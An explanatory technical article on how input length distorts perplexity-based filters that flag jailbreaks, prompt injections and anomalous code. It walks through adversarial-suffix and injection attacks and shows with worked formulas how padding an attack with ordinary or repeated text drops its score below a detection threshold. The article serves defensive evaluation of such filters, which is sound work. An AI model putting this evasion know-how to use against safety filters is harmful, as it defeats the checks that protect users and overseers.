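# Length confounding in perplexity-based detectors of anomalous prompts and code

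## What does a perplexity detector measure?

A perplexity detector is a security filter that uses a language model to measure how predictable an input is. The input may be a chat prompt, an email for an AI assistant to read, or a computer program. If the input is too unpredictable, the filter flags it as a possible attack. The usual score is an average over the whole input, but in practice it varies with length as well as content. A filter can therefore flag an input because of its length while its operators believe it has detected an attack.

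### From one word to a score

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice, large models work on tokens, which are often pieces of words. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (Hyndman and Frazier, 2026) credits the word "surprisal" to Tribus in 1961. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds about 0.69 nats.

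A model might split the sentence "Please reset my password." into five tokens and assign them the following probabilities, which are invented for this example.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Please | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| reset | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| my | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| password | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, 0.00005. Adding the five surprisals gives the total cross-entropy, 9.90 nats, which is the same information on a logarithmic scale. Software works with the sum because a product of many small probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store.

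The total is a poor score for comparing texts, since no token can lower it and almost every token raises it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) makes the point with two books: any model will give *War and Peace* a far smaller likelihood than *The Little Prince*, whatever the quality of the prose. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average cross-entropy, here 9.90 / 5 = 1.98 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

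perplexity = exp( (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n )

where s₁ to sₙ are the surprisals of the n tokens. For the example it comes to about 7.25, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among seven or so equally likely tokens. *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this reading with a language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any sequence. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of only 1.89 on four reds followed by a blue.

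If "password" is changed to "walrus" and the model gives that word a probability of 0.00001, with the rest of the table unchanged, its surprisal is 11.5 nats, the average rises to 4.10, and the perplexity jumps from 7 to 60. Average cross-entropy and perplexity always rank inputs in the same order, so any threshold on one has an equivalent threshold on the other. But the exponential stretches the top of the scale, which makes averages of perplexity less steady than averages in nats. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports a mean perplexity of 412 with a standard deviation of 3,546 for 2,786 passages from well-edited Wikipedia articles, so a few extreme passages dominated the mean.

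Predictive entropy is a related quantity that some newer detectors use. It is the surprisal to expect at a position before the next token is known, and it comes from the model's whole list of probabilities:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "Please reset my" the model gives "password" 0.4, "account" 0.3, "phone" 0.2 and "router" almost all of the remaining 0.1. The predictive entropy is then about 1.28 nats. "Password" is a little less surprising than that and "router" a good deal more. "Walrus" would leave the entropy at its own position untouched, because the entropy does not depend on which token actually arrives, but it could change the entropy at every later position. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a detector that watches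 this stream of entropies for a lasting rise.

Perplexity depends on both the text and how it is scored. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that the way a model splits text into tokens directly affects the result. The amount of preceding text the model can see also affects it. In the guide's example, GPT-2's perplexity on the same Wikipedia text is 19.44 when the software cuts the text into separate blocks, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap so that most tokens have more context.

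### From a score to a decision

The first step in building a detector is to choose the scoring model, which need not be the model being protected. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) scores prompts with GPT-2, a 2019 model that was small by 2023 standards. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild et al., 2023) takes the probabilities from the chat models being defended.

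The filter then runs the input through the scoring model and combines the surprisals of all the tokens into one number, usually their average. A variant called windowed perplexity splits the input into short stretches, ten tokens long in Jain and colleagues' version, and keeps the score of the most surprising stretch.

The standard way to set the threshold is to score a sample of benign traffic and pick the value that only a chosen share of it, say 1%, exceeds. Hyndman and Frazier justify this statistically and give a rule of thumb that at least ten benign observations should fall beyond the threshold. A 1% threshold therefore needs about 1,000 benign inputs, and a 0.1% threshold about 10,000. The chosen rate holds only as long as live traffic resembles the sample, so a threshold fitted to essays may flag a different share of greetings.

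Published detectors do not all follow this recipe. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Their filter flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions on average across five models, and the windowed version flagged about 9%. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a toolkit of safety filters, describes a rule whose default threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 known attacks. This threshold catches 49 of those 50 by construction, so the catch rate is not evidence of how well the rule detects new attacks.

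Finally, the filter passes or flags the input. Flagged inputs are not necessarily refused. Jain and colleagues suggest handing flagged prompts to other defences, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried using their entropy detector to select which prompts a slower, more compute-intensive safety classifier should examine.

### Why an attack might look improbable

The best-known use of perplexity detectors is against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In the attack that Jain and colleagues tested, an optimiser appends 20 tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request and adjusts them over 500 steps until the model stops refusing. The optimiser picks tokens for their effect on the target model, and the basic version of its objective doesn't reward readability. One published suffix contains the run "similarlyNow write oppositeley". Almost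 none of the suffix's tokens follow naturally from the ones before, so their surprisals are high.

In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that an assistant will read for someone else, such as an email awaiting a summary. A command to a machine in the middle of a message to a person changes the subject and tone, so a model would plausibly assign low probability to its first few tokens. Some injections are also garbled on purpose. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies attacks that try to make Google's Gemini models send out a user's passport number. Randomly dropping vowels and switching capitals in one such instruction raised its success rate from 8% to 44% on the prompts used to develop it. Other injections in the study read like routine office email, such as a polite note about registration for a cultural exchange programme,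 and these give a perplexity filter much less signal.

Perplexity detectors for code rely on what researchers call naturalness, which is how predictable a program is to a model trained on other programs. Programmers repeat idioms, so such a model can predict much of a file it has never seen. A hidden backdoor, or a snippet planted to corrupt a coding model's training data, might stand out by departing from those idioms, but it might equally be a few ordinary-looking lines.

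In all three cases the filter measures improbability, and plenty of improbable text is harmless. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities among benign prompts that contained mathematics, program code, misspellings or languages other than English, and some benign prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. The filter can also miss handwritten jailbreaks, such as role-plays with a cast of characters, because they are fluent prose and score as ordinary text. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 such prompts at five perplexity thresholds across six models. The filter flagged none of them in 3,000 records, though the records overlap heavily because they reuse the same 100 prompts. Handwritten attacks can even score below benign traffic. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) describes perplexity as "essentially performing reverse detection"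 on them, and suggests this may be because its benign prompts had fairly high perplexity to begin with.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a filter examines 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 |
| Benign | 495 | 9,405 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, here 90 of 585, or 15%. Precision is low despite the high recall and low false positive rate because attacks are rare. This is usually the case, and in Alon and Kamfonas's data attacks made up less than 1% of inputs.

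Studies define true and false positives slightly differently. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* counts a true positive only when the injection would otherwise have succeeded, and uses a separate "attack detection rate" for all injections. It measures false positives on spam emails without injected instructions, a narrower sample than a full inbox.

The F-beta score folds precision and recall into one figure:

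Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The Fβ score gives recall more weight than precision when β is above 1, and less when β is below 1. For the table above, F1 is 0.26 and F2 is 0.46. Alon and Kamfonas used β = 2 because they considered a missed attack worse than a rejected question.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen benign input, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that attacks tend to score lower than benign inputs. AUROC still depends on which benign inputs the testers collected. Alshaalan and Rodrigues deliberately picked benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of three families of fluent attack. The AUROC of whole-prompt perplexity over their full set of attacks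 was then within 0.04 of 0.5 on all six models they tried.

### Length as a confounder

A two-word greeting and a long essay can both be ordinary and still receive very different perplexities. Among the Wikipedia passages that Wang and colleagues scored, those shorter than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and the values fell and steadied as the passages grew longer. Two of their sentences about the emperor Nero score 77.3 and 187.9 separately, but 60.6 when joined. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports a short, sensible Chinese sentence whose perplexity drops from 17.21 to 5.85 when a long string of nonsense words is put in front of it. Standard software does not score the first token, which has nothing before it, so a one-token message such as "Hi" leaves no surprisals to average, and Alon and Kamfonas got an undefined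 result for it.

These differences become a problem for security when length is also related to whether an input is an attack. Length is then a confounder, a variable related to both the score and the attack label. It can create an association between the two, hide one that exists, or reverse its direction. This can happen whenever the collected attacks and benign inputs differ in length, even if length does not cause an input to be malicious.

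Suppose, with invented figures, that every greeting-sized input scores 300 and every essay-sized input scores 20, whatever the sender's purpose. The score then adds no information about attacks beyond the input's length. If the testers' attacks are all greeting-sized commands and their benign inputs are all essays, every attack outscores every benign input and the AUROC is 1. A program that counted tokens and flagged short inputs would do equally well. If the attacks are essay-sized and the benign inputs are greetings, the AUROC is 0. It is 0.5 only when both groups have the same mix of lengths.

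Using one threshold for all lengths can also make a detector miss a real anomaly. Suppose an essay-length attack scores 100, five times as high as an ordinary essay. It stands out clearly among other essays, but a filter that has to let greetings through needs a threshold above 300, so the attack passes.

Alon and Kamfonas's data partly fit this second pattern. Their suffix attacks were fairly long, because each was a complete request plus a suffix, while many of the benign prompts with extremely high perplexities were very short. These short prompts overlapped with the attacks on perplexity alone, but plotting length against perplexity made the two groups easy to tell apart.

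## Why does average cross-entropy depend on the length of the input?

Dividing total surprisal by the number of tokens would remove length from the expected score only if every token had the same expected surprisal, regardless of its position or the kind of text. Even then, scores would vary more among short texts, because each score averages over fewer tokens. In practice, three other effects also make the score depend on length: the model has little context for tokens near the start, an anomalous passage of fixed size makes up a smaller share of a longer input, and people write different things in short messages than in long ones. All four effects can contribute to the same plot of perplexity against length.

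### The opening of a text is hard to predict

A model that has read 400 tokens of a cookery column has a fair idea of what may come next. At the first token it has almost nothing to go on. A simple curve captures the usual pattern:

expected surprisal at position i = h + A × i^(−a)

Here h is the level at which surprisal settles once there is plenty of context, A is the extra surprisal at the first token, and a sets how quickly the extra fades. With h = 3, A = 5 and a = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the first token costs 8 nats and the hundredth 3.5. The average over an input of n tokens is then

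h + (A / n) × (1^(−a) + 2^(−a) + … + n^(−a))

| Tokens in input | Surprisal of last token (nats) | Average (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 510 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 134 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 51 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 31 |

Perplexity falls by a factor of 16 as the input gets longer, even though the text is equally ordinary in every row. The average falls more slowly than the surprisal of individual tokens because it still includes the high-surprisal tokens at the start. With these values, the average surprisal of a long input exceeds h by about twice as much as the surprisal of its last token does.

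Measurements support a falling curve, but the fitted shapes differ. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that loss, the average surprisal over many texts, falls as a power law with token position in a 1,024-token context. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) uses the same form as the curve above, as a rough approximation. In that version, the first token's surprisal equals the unigram entropy, as expected from a model that uses only token frequencies. *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) instead fits a hyperbola that levels off at a floor.

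In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of model from scratch on machine-written short stories and on Wikipedia articles. Early in the context, each doubling of the number of preceding tokens lowered surprisal by about 20% on the stories and 17% on Wikipedia (exponents of 0.325 and 0.265). They fitted these exponents without a floor, so the exponents are not estimates of *a* in the curve above. Different architectures gave consistent exponents on the same dataset, which suggests that the decline comes mainly from the text rather than the model's design.

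Part of the penalty on short inputs comes from the choice of scoring model, because a model trained on long passages has to spread its capacity over all positions. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that modestly sized models trained on eight-token contexts could beat its largest long-context models on the earliest tokens.

Openings might also be hard because writers introduce names and topics there. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) describes a way to separate this effect from that of missing context. Rotating each sequence to start at a random point makes the text at every position equally hard on average, so any fall in surprisal must come from the added context. Cagnetta and colleagues' sampling does something similar, because they cut passages from a continuous stream of documents, and a passage need not begin where a document does.

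In *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) measured surprisal in real documents from their beginnings. They tested Genzel and Charniak's 2002 proposal that writers spread information evenly, so a reader who uses all the context should find the four-hundredth word as surprising as the fourth. If language models behaved like that reader, the position effect would disappear. Instead, average surprisal under GPT-2 models dropped sharply at the start of articles in all three of the large news collections they used, two in English and one in Arabic. After that drop, surprisal kept declining gently in *New York Times* articles, rose before levelling off in the other English collection, and rose slowly and then fell again in the Arabic one. The simple curve therefore describes the first few dozen words better than the rest.

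Larger GPT-2 models gave lower surprisals on the *New York Times* articles but showed the same decline. The opening words were much easier to predict when the model saw the article's headline first, but after 100 words the headline made little difference. A filter that scores a message with the earlier turns of the conversation as context would plausibly show a weaker position effect for the same reason.

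We can calculate the size of the effect on a single sentence from examples given by Wang and colleagues. They split a 34-token passage about the Great Fire of Rome into two sentences of 17 tokens each. Scored alone, the sentences have perplexities of 62.8 and 65.7, or about 4.1 and 4.2 nats per token. Scored together, they have a perplexity of 31.9, or about 3.5 nats per token. The first sentence has the same context in both cases, so the whole reduction comes from the second, whose average must have fallen to about 2.8 nats. The second sentence therefore has a perplexity of about 66 on its own and about 16 after the first. The opening of a text is less predictable than the rest, but the resulting gap between short and long texts doesn't measure how odd their content is.

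Researchers who compare surprisal across texts often choose their samples to avoid this problem. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, dropped the first 64 tokens of every document "to remove any warm-up effects" and clipped all documents to 400 tokens. *Look It Up* (2026), a study of hidden signals that mark text as machine-generated, cites the warning about perplexity on short texts and compares passages of 200 tokens. A prompt filter has to handle inputs of any length, and many prompts are shorter than 64 tokens.

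### Averages over few tokens are noisy

Suppose that the position effect did not exist and that every token of ordinary text had an expected surprisal of 3 nats, with a standard deviation σ of 3 nats around it. If the tokens varied independently, the standard deviation of the average over n tokens would be

σ / √n

That is 1.34 nats for 5 tokens, 0.67 for 20 and 0.13 for 500. If the averages are normally distributed, a filter that flags any input averaging more than 5 nats, a perplexity of about 148, would flag roughly 7% of ordinary 5-token inputs, 0.14% of 20-token inputs and practically none of 500 tokens. Nearly all its false alarms would be short inputs, even though short inputs are no more surprising on average than long ones. Unusually low averages are also more common among short inputs, so a short attack can fall below the threshold by chance.

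Noise widens the spread of average cross-entropy, measured in nats, without changing its mean. It does raise mean perplexity, because perplexity is the exponential of average cross-entropy. Under the same assumptions, mean perplexity is exp(3 + σ²/2n), or about 49 for 5-token inputs and 20 for 500-token inputs. Noise alone would therefore make mean perplexity fall as inputs get longer.

Neighbouring tokens are not independent, however. A difficult clause may contain several surprising words in a row, and a familiar phrase several easy ones. If ρₖ is the correlation between the surprisals of tokens k places apart, the variance of the average becomes

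(σ² / n) × (1 + 2 × [(1 − 1/n)ρ₁ + (1 − 2/n)ρ₂ + …])

Positive correlations make the bracket larger than 1. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring tokens and halves with each further step, the bracket approaches 3, so averaging over 300 tokens reduces the spread only as much as averaging over 100 independent ones would. The spread still shrinks as 1/√n, but it is larger than it would be for independent tokens. *Adam's Law* (2026) uses a 1/√n estimate for errors in sentence-level loss and states that the token-level errors must be weakly correlated and average about zero.

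If correlations between surprisals fade very slowly with distance, the spread of their average would shrink as n^(H−1) instead of n^(−1/2). The Hurst exponent, H, is 0.5 for unrelated values and approaches 1 as long-range dependence strengthens. Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024), in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, estimated H at 0.70 for text and 0.79 for code from GitHub, using surprisals from Google's PaLM 2. With H at 0.70, making an input a hundred times longer would cut the spread by a factor of about 4, compared with 10 for unrelated values.

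They also measured the spread directly. The standard deviation of summed surprisal over τ tokens grew as τ^0.49, so the spread of the average shrank as τ^(−0.51), very nearly the 1/√n rule. The exponent for code was also 0.49. The two methods can give different exponents, because the exponents coincide only for an idealised random process. The direct measurement is the better guide for a filter, and it suggests that correlation does not much change how quickly averages settle.

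That result describes variation inside documents, since Alabdulmohsin and colleagues first rescaled the surprisals to a mean of zero. Different documents settle at different levels. A chemistry abstract stays harder to predict than a form letter however long both are, so the spread across inputs looks more like

√(b² + σ²/n)

where b is the standard deviation between documents. If b is 0.5 nats and σ is 3, the spread is 1.43 nats at 5 tokens and 0.52 at 500, instead of 0.13. Length removes the noise within an input and leaves the differences of topic and style.

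A different way of handling dependence is to compare each surprisal with the predictive entropy at its position. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, did this for text that a model generates itself. At every position the model's own probabilities give both the predictive entropy and the standard deviation λᵢ of the surprisal around it. For the choice between "password", "account", "phone" and "router" in the earlier example, λᵢ is about 0.43 nats. The gap between the text's average surprisal and its average predictive entropy then has a typical size of

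λ = (1/n) × √(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

which shrinks roughly as 1/√n when the λᵢ stay similar. This doesn't require independent tokens. Whatever has come before, the next surprisal equals the predictive entropy on average, so the deviations have no tendency to build up in one direction. Mudireddy and colleagues also argue, less formally, for a bound known as Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most a quarter of such texts should stray more than 2λ. The passages they generated with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B stayed within that range.

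The guarantee does not extend to text from other sources. Under Llama 3.1 8B, an article from *Harper's Magazine* scored several λ above its predictive entropy, while an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, which the model had evidently memorised, scored several λ below. Scores for user prompts likewise become steadier with more tokens, but they need not settle near the model's predictive entropy.

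### A fixed-size anomaly gets diluted

An attack is often a small odd piece inside a larger ordinary one. Let the ordinary part have m tokens with an average surprisal of r, and the odd part k tokens with an average of s. The total is mr + ks, and dividing by the number of tokens gives

average = (m × r + k × s) / (m + k) = r + (s − r) × k / (m + k)

The odd part therefore raises the average above r in proportion to its share of the tokens. The perplexity of the whole input is a weighted geometric mean of the two parts' perplexities.

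Suppose an adversarial suffix has 20 tokens at 9 nats each. If it follows a 15-token request at 4 nats per token, the average over the whole prompt is (60 + 180) / 35 = 6.86 nats, a perplexity of about 950. If it follows 500 tokens of ordinary text at 3 nats each, the average is (1,500 + 180) / 520 = 3.23 nats, a perplexity of about 25. The ordinary text alone would have a perplexity of about 20. A threshold of 100 catches the first attack and misses the second, although the suffix is equally improbable in both.

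The formula also shows how much ordinary text it takes to hide the suffix. If the threshold on the average is T, with T between r and s, the input passes as soon as

m ≥ k × (s − T) / (T − r)

With a threshold perplexity of 100 (T = 4.6 nats) and ordinary text at 3 nats, that happens at 55 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. Highly predictable padding works faster because it lowers r. Wang and colleagues found that repeating the last ten tokens of a Wikipedia passage twelve more times lowered their sample's mean perplexity from 412 to under 5. They were studying text quality, but the same method would work equally well for an attacker.

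As the input length n grows, the suffix's contribution to the average shrinks as 1/n, but the noise from ordinary text shrinks only as 1/√n. In the 35-token attack, the suffix adds 2.9 nats, against noise of about 0.5 (again taking σ as 3). In the 520-token attack, it adds 0.23 nats against 0.13. If documents also differ from one another by 0.5 nats, the longer attack's suffix adds too little to distinguish it from ordinary variation in topic. A filter can therefore miss a short anomaly in a long input even if it compares that input only with other long inputs.

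The formula is exact when r and s are averages over tokens scored within the full input. Averages from parts scored separately can give the wrong result. In the Great Fire example, combining the two sentences' separate scores gives a perplexity of 64 for the passage, twice the true value. An odd stretch may also make the ordinary words after it harder to predict, which would spread the anomaly over more tokens.

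Dilution comes only from averaging, so a list of each token's surprisal would still show the surprising tokens. Windowed perplexity relies on this, though a longer input also has more windows that might score high by chance. When attacks have similar suffixes but requests of different lengths, dilution makes their perplexity fall along a curve as length increases. In simulation, the formula is enough to reproduce the curve in Alon and Kamfonas's scatter plot.

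### Short and long inputs are different kinds of text

The effects described so far would appear even if every short input were a random cut from a long one, but real short inputs also differ in content. They include greetings, search terms, product names, error codes and one-word answers. The short items in Wang and colleagues' Wikipedia sample include a section heading (perplexity 953) and a line crediting a guitarist (perplexity 711). Neither is a sentence, and both would be somewhat unusual at any length. The study's plot of perplexity against length therefore reflects both missing context and differences in content.

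*What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* plots average perplexity against average text length for a range of datasets and finds that perplexity is lower for datasets with longer texts. But short-text and long-text datasets usually come from different sources, so comparing them can't show how much of the relationship is due to length itself.

The benign prompts that Alon and Kamfonas assembled from seven collections show how the mixture arises in security data. Some of the longer prompts are passages from reading-comprehension tests, with a fixed instruction added in front. Many of the shortest are single turns from people's conversations with GPT-4, such as "389", "conservative" and "thanks", which, as Alon and Kamfonas note, make little sense alone but do as replies. Including the preceding question in the filter's input would make such replies less odd, but a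 string of symbols or a phrase in a language the scoring model handles badly would still be odd.

An evaluator could separate the effect of content from that of context by cutting long benign inputs down to their first 20 tokens and scoring them alongside messages that are naturally 20 tokens long. The difference in average cross-entropy between the full texts and their cut versions would measure the effect of length on the same kind of writing. Any difference between the cut versions and the natural messages would come mostly from what people write in short messages. Wang and colleagues' split sentences are a small version of the first comparison.

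At the other end of the scale, the scoring model may not read the whole input. GPT-2 can take in 1,024 tokens at once. Software that meets a longer text has to cut it, split it into blocks or slide a window along it, and the choice changes the score. Suppose that a 20-token suffix at 9 nats follows 3,000 ordinary tokens at 3 nats:

| What the software scores | Average (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
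| First 1,024 tokens | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| Last 1,024 tokens | 3.12 | 22.6 |
| All 3,020 tokens | 3.04 | 20.9 |

Keeping only the beginning of the input removes the suffix. Keeping only the end preserves the suffix and prevents its share from falling below 20 in 1,024 tokens. In both cases, plotting the score against full input length is misleading beyond 1,024 tokens, because the score reflects only part of the input.

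Splitting a long document into blocks can also raise its average cross-entropy, because the model starts each block with no memory of the one before. In an example from *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a model with a 2,048-token context scores a 4,500-token document in three blocks, the last only about 400 tokens long, so the document has three openings that are hard to predict instead of one. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) calls this the "early token curse" and recommends overlapping windows. It attributes most of its own model's improvement on longer inputs to having fewer such openings. A rise in perplexity just above the context limit may therefore come from how the software splits the text and not from the text itself.

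### Total surprisal errs in the opposite direction

Summing the surprisals instead of averaging them preserves the suffix's full contribution. In the example above, the suffix adds 120 nats more than ordinary tokens would, whether the long prompt has 500 tokens or 5,000. But every ordinary token also raises the total, as *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) notes. A harmless 500-token essay at 3 nats per token totals 1,500 nats, while the short attack with a perplexity of 950 totals only 240. A threshold between those totals would flag the essay and pass the attack.

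Linguists face the same choice between total and mean when they compare single words. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compares the probabilities that models give to singular and plural verbs, some of which the models split into two tokens. The total penalises a two-token verb for having an extra term. The mean over-corrects. After the early stages of training, the two-token singular always outscored the one-token plural, whether or not it was the grammatical choice. This may be because the second token of a word is easy to predict from the first. For example, if a one-token verb has a loss of 4.6 nats and the tokens of a two-token verb have losses of 5.0 and 0.1, the two-token verb scores slightly worse on the total (5.1) but far better on the mean (2.55).

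Some scores fall between the two. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes one called PenLP, which researchers use to match model probabilities to people's judgements of how acceptable a sentence is. In terms of surprisal it is

total surprisal / ((5 + n) / 6)^α

With α = 0, this is the total. With α = 1, it is close to a rescaled mean for long inputs, and the added 5 reduces the penalty on short ones. On the illustrative curve from the start of this section, the α = 1 version stays between about 19 and 24 for inputs of 5 to 500 tokens, while the plain mean drops from 6.2 to 3.4. That stability depends on the curve's invented values, and a model with a different position effect would need a different correction.

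Dividing by length is still better than not dividing for some purposes. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) tested how well several scores separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The mean and a variant that also adjusts for rare words consistently did best, but neither exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Sentences in such tests vary much less in length than the messages a security filter receives, which may range from "thanks" to a 3,000-token report.

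## What did length do in the first perplexity detectors of jailbreaks?

A detector can use the length of the input as a second feature instead of choosing between total and average. Alon and Kamfonas did this in one of the earliest studies of perplexity filtering, posted in August 2023 and revised that November. Perplexity and token count together picked out suffix attacks much better than perplexity alone, because length had obscured a real signal. It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to attacks of a different length.

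### The 2023 experiment

Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 attack prompts with code for suffix attacks that Andy Zou and colleagues had published earlier that year. They added 79 human-written jailbreaks from a public collection of prompts said to work on GPT-4. The benign prompts came from seven other public collections.

| Benign collection | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Tapir | 116,862 | Instructions for training chat models |
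| Open-Platypus | 24,926 | Science and reasoning problems |
| SQuAD v2 | 11,873 | Passages with a question |
| Instructional code search | 10,000 | Python coding instructions |
| Puffin | 6,994 | Human turns from chats with GPT-4 |
| SuperGLUE (BoolQ) | 3,270 | Passages with a yes/no question |
| DocRED | 998 | Multi-sentence passages |

That makes about 175,000 benign prompts, two thirds of them from Tapir. Attacks make up 0.8% of the whole.

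Some of the lengths reflect how Alon and Kamfonas prepared the data. Their template for SQuAD adds 31 words of fixed instructions to every passage and question, so no SQuAD prompt can be as short as a greeting. For Puffin they drew two samples, one with every human turn and one with only the 3,000 opening messages. They considered the opening messages closer in structure to the attacks. The choice affects prompt length because one-word replies usually come later in a conversation.

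Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of every prompt, then compared fixed perplexity thresholds with a classifier that received both the perplexity and the token count. The classifier was LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees and adds up their outputs. Each tree divides the prompts by simple cut-offs, such as a perplexity above 800 or a length below 12 tokens. Together the trees can mark out almost any region on a plot of perplexity against length.

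They tested the detectors on held-out data that included 23 of the 79 human-written jailbreaks, which suggests that they held out somewhat more than a quarter of the prompts. They measured performance with F2, which gives extra weight to missed attacks.

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
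| Classifier with perplexity and token count | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks. According to the study's text, these were the only attacks it missed, but the results table also lists four missed machine-generated attacks.

### Why token count helped

The F2 scores contain enough information to estimate what kind of errors each detector made. In terms of counts, the formula is

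F2 = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false alarms)

so one missed attack costs as much as four false alarms. If the two columns of scores differ only by the 23 human-written jailbreaks, and each detector missed all of them, we can solve for the number of attacks caught and for the remaining cost, 4 × missed + false alarms. The cost comes to about 270 for the threshold of 400, 150 for the threshold of 1,000 and 16 for the classifier. Each detector caught somewhere around 350 machine-generated attacks.

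At a threshold of 400, the cost must consist mostly of false alarms, because hardly any suffix attacks scored that low. About 270 false alarms would be only about 0.6% of the benign test prompts but four in ten of the flagged prompts, because the data contain so few attacks. Raising the threshold to 1,000 removed most of the false alarms but let through perhaps one or two dozen suffix attacks. The classifier avoided nearly all errors of both kinds. Its remaining cost of 16 could come from four missed attacks and almost no false alarms, which would match the table, or from 16 false alarms and no missed attacks, which would match the text.

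Token count helped because the benign prompts with extreme perplexities were often much shorter than the attacks. On the illustrative curve for the opening of a text, an ordinary three-token message averages 6.8 nats per token, a perplexity of about 900, which is above the threshold of 400. A 42-token one averages 4.4 nats, a perplexity of about 80. A perplexity of 1,000 is therefore normal for a greeting but very unusual for two or three sentences. The classifier could ignore high scores on very short inputs and use a lower threshold for the rest.

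Length was a confounder here that weakened the apparent success of perplexity instead of creating it, so removing its influence should improve the detector.

### The straight line in the attack data

Alon and Kamfonas also noticed that, among the machine-generated attacks, perplexity fell along a nearly straight line as the prompts got longer when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, set out to reproduce and explain this pattern. Its author wrote it with the AI model Claude as a course project.

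The reproduction used GPT-2 and, for the human-written jailbreaks, the same 79 prompts. The new perplexities typically differed from the originals by 0.2%, so the two studies almost certainly computed the score the same way. A sample of 2,000 SQuAD prompts also matched the original plot closely. The machine-generated attacks came from eight different datasets, but those up to about 60 tokens long formed the same sloping line.

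Both plots also show a separate cluster of attack prompts with perplexities of about 10 to 20. These are the optimiser's starting points, with twenty exclamation marks in place of the suffix. Alon and Kamfonas found that these prompts did not work as attacks. They reported that nearly 90% of the prompts they evaluated had perplexities above 1,000, and the starting points may account for some of the rest.

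The post uses a simulation with four main parameters to explain the line. Each simulated prompt has a request of about 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of 10 and a suffix of about 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. All four values vary a little between prompts, and the request length varies most, with a standard deviation of 4 tokens. The simulation averages the log perplexities of the two parts, weighted by token count, which is the dilution formula for a fixed-size anomaly. The simulated points fell almost exactly on top of the real ones.

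With the suffix fixed at its average length and perplexity, the formula gives the following scores.

| Tokens in request | Tokens in whole prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 4,390 |
| 14 | 42 | 1,840 |
| 20 | 48 | 960 |
| 32 | 60 | 385 |
| 100 | 128 | 55 |
| 500 | 528 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1,028 | 12 |

A 20-token request is enough to bring the prompt's perplexity below the threshold of 1,000, and a 32-token request brings it below 400. About a tenth of the simulated requests have 20 tokens or more, so dilution alone could put a noticeable share of working attacks below the higher threshold.

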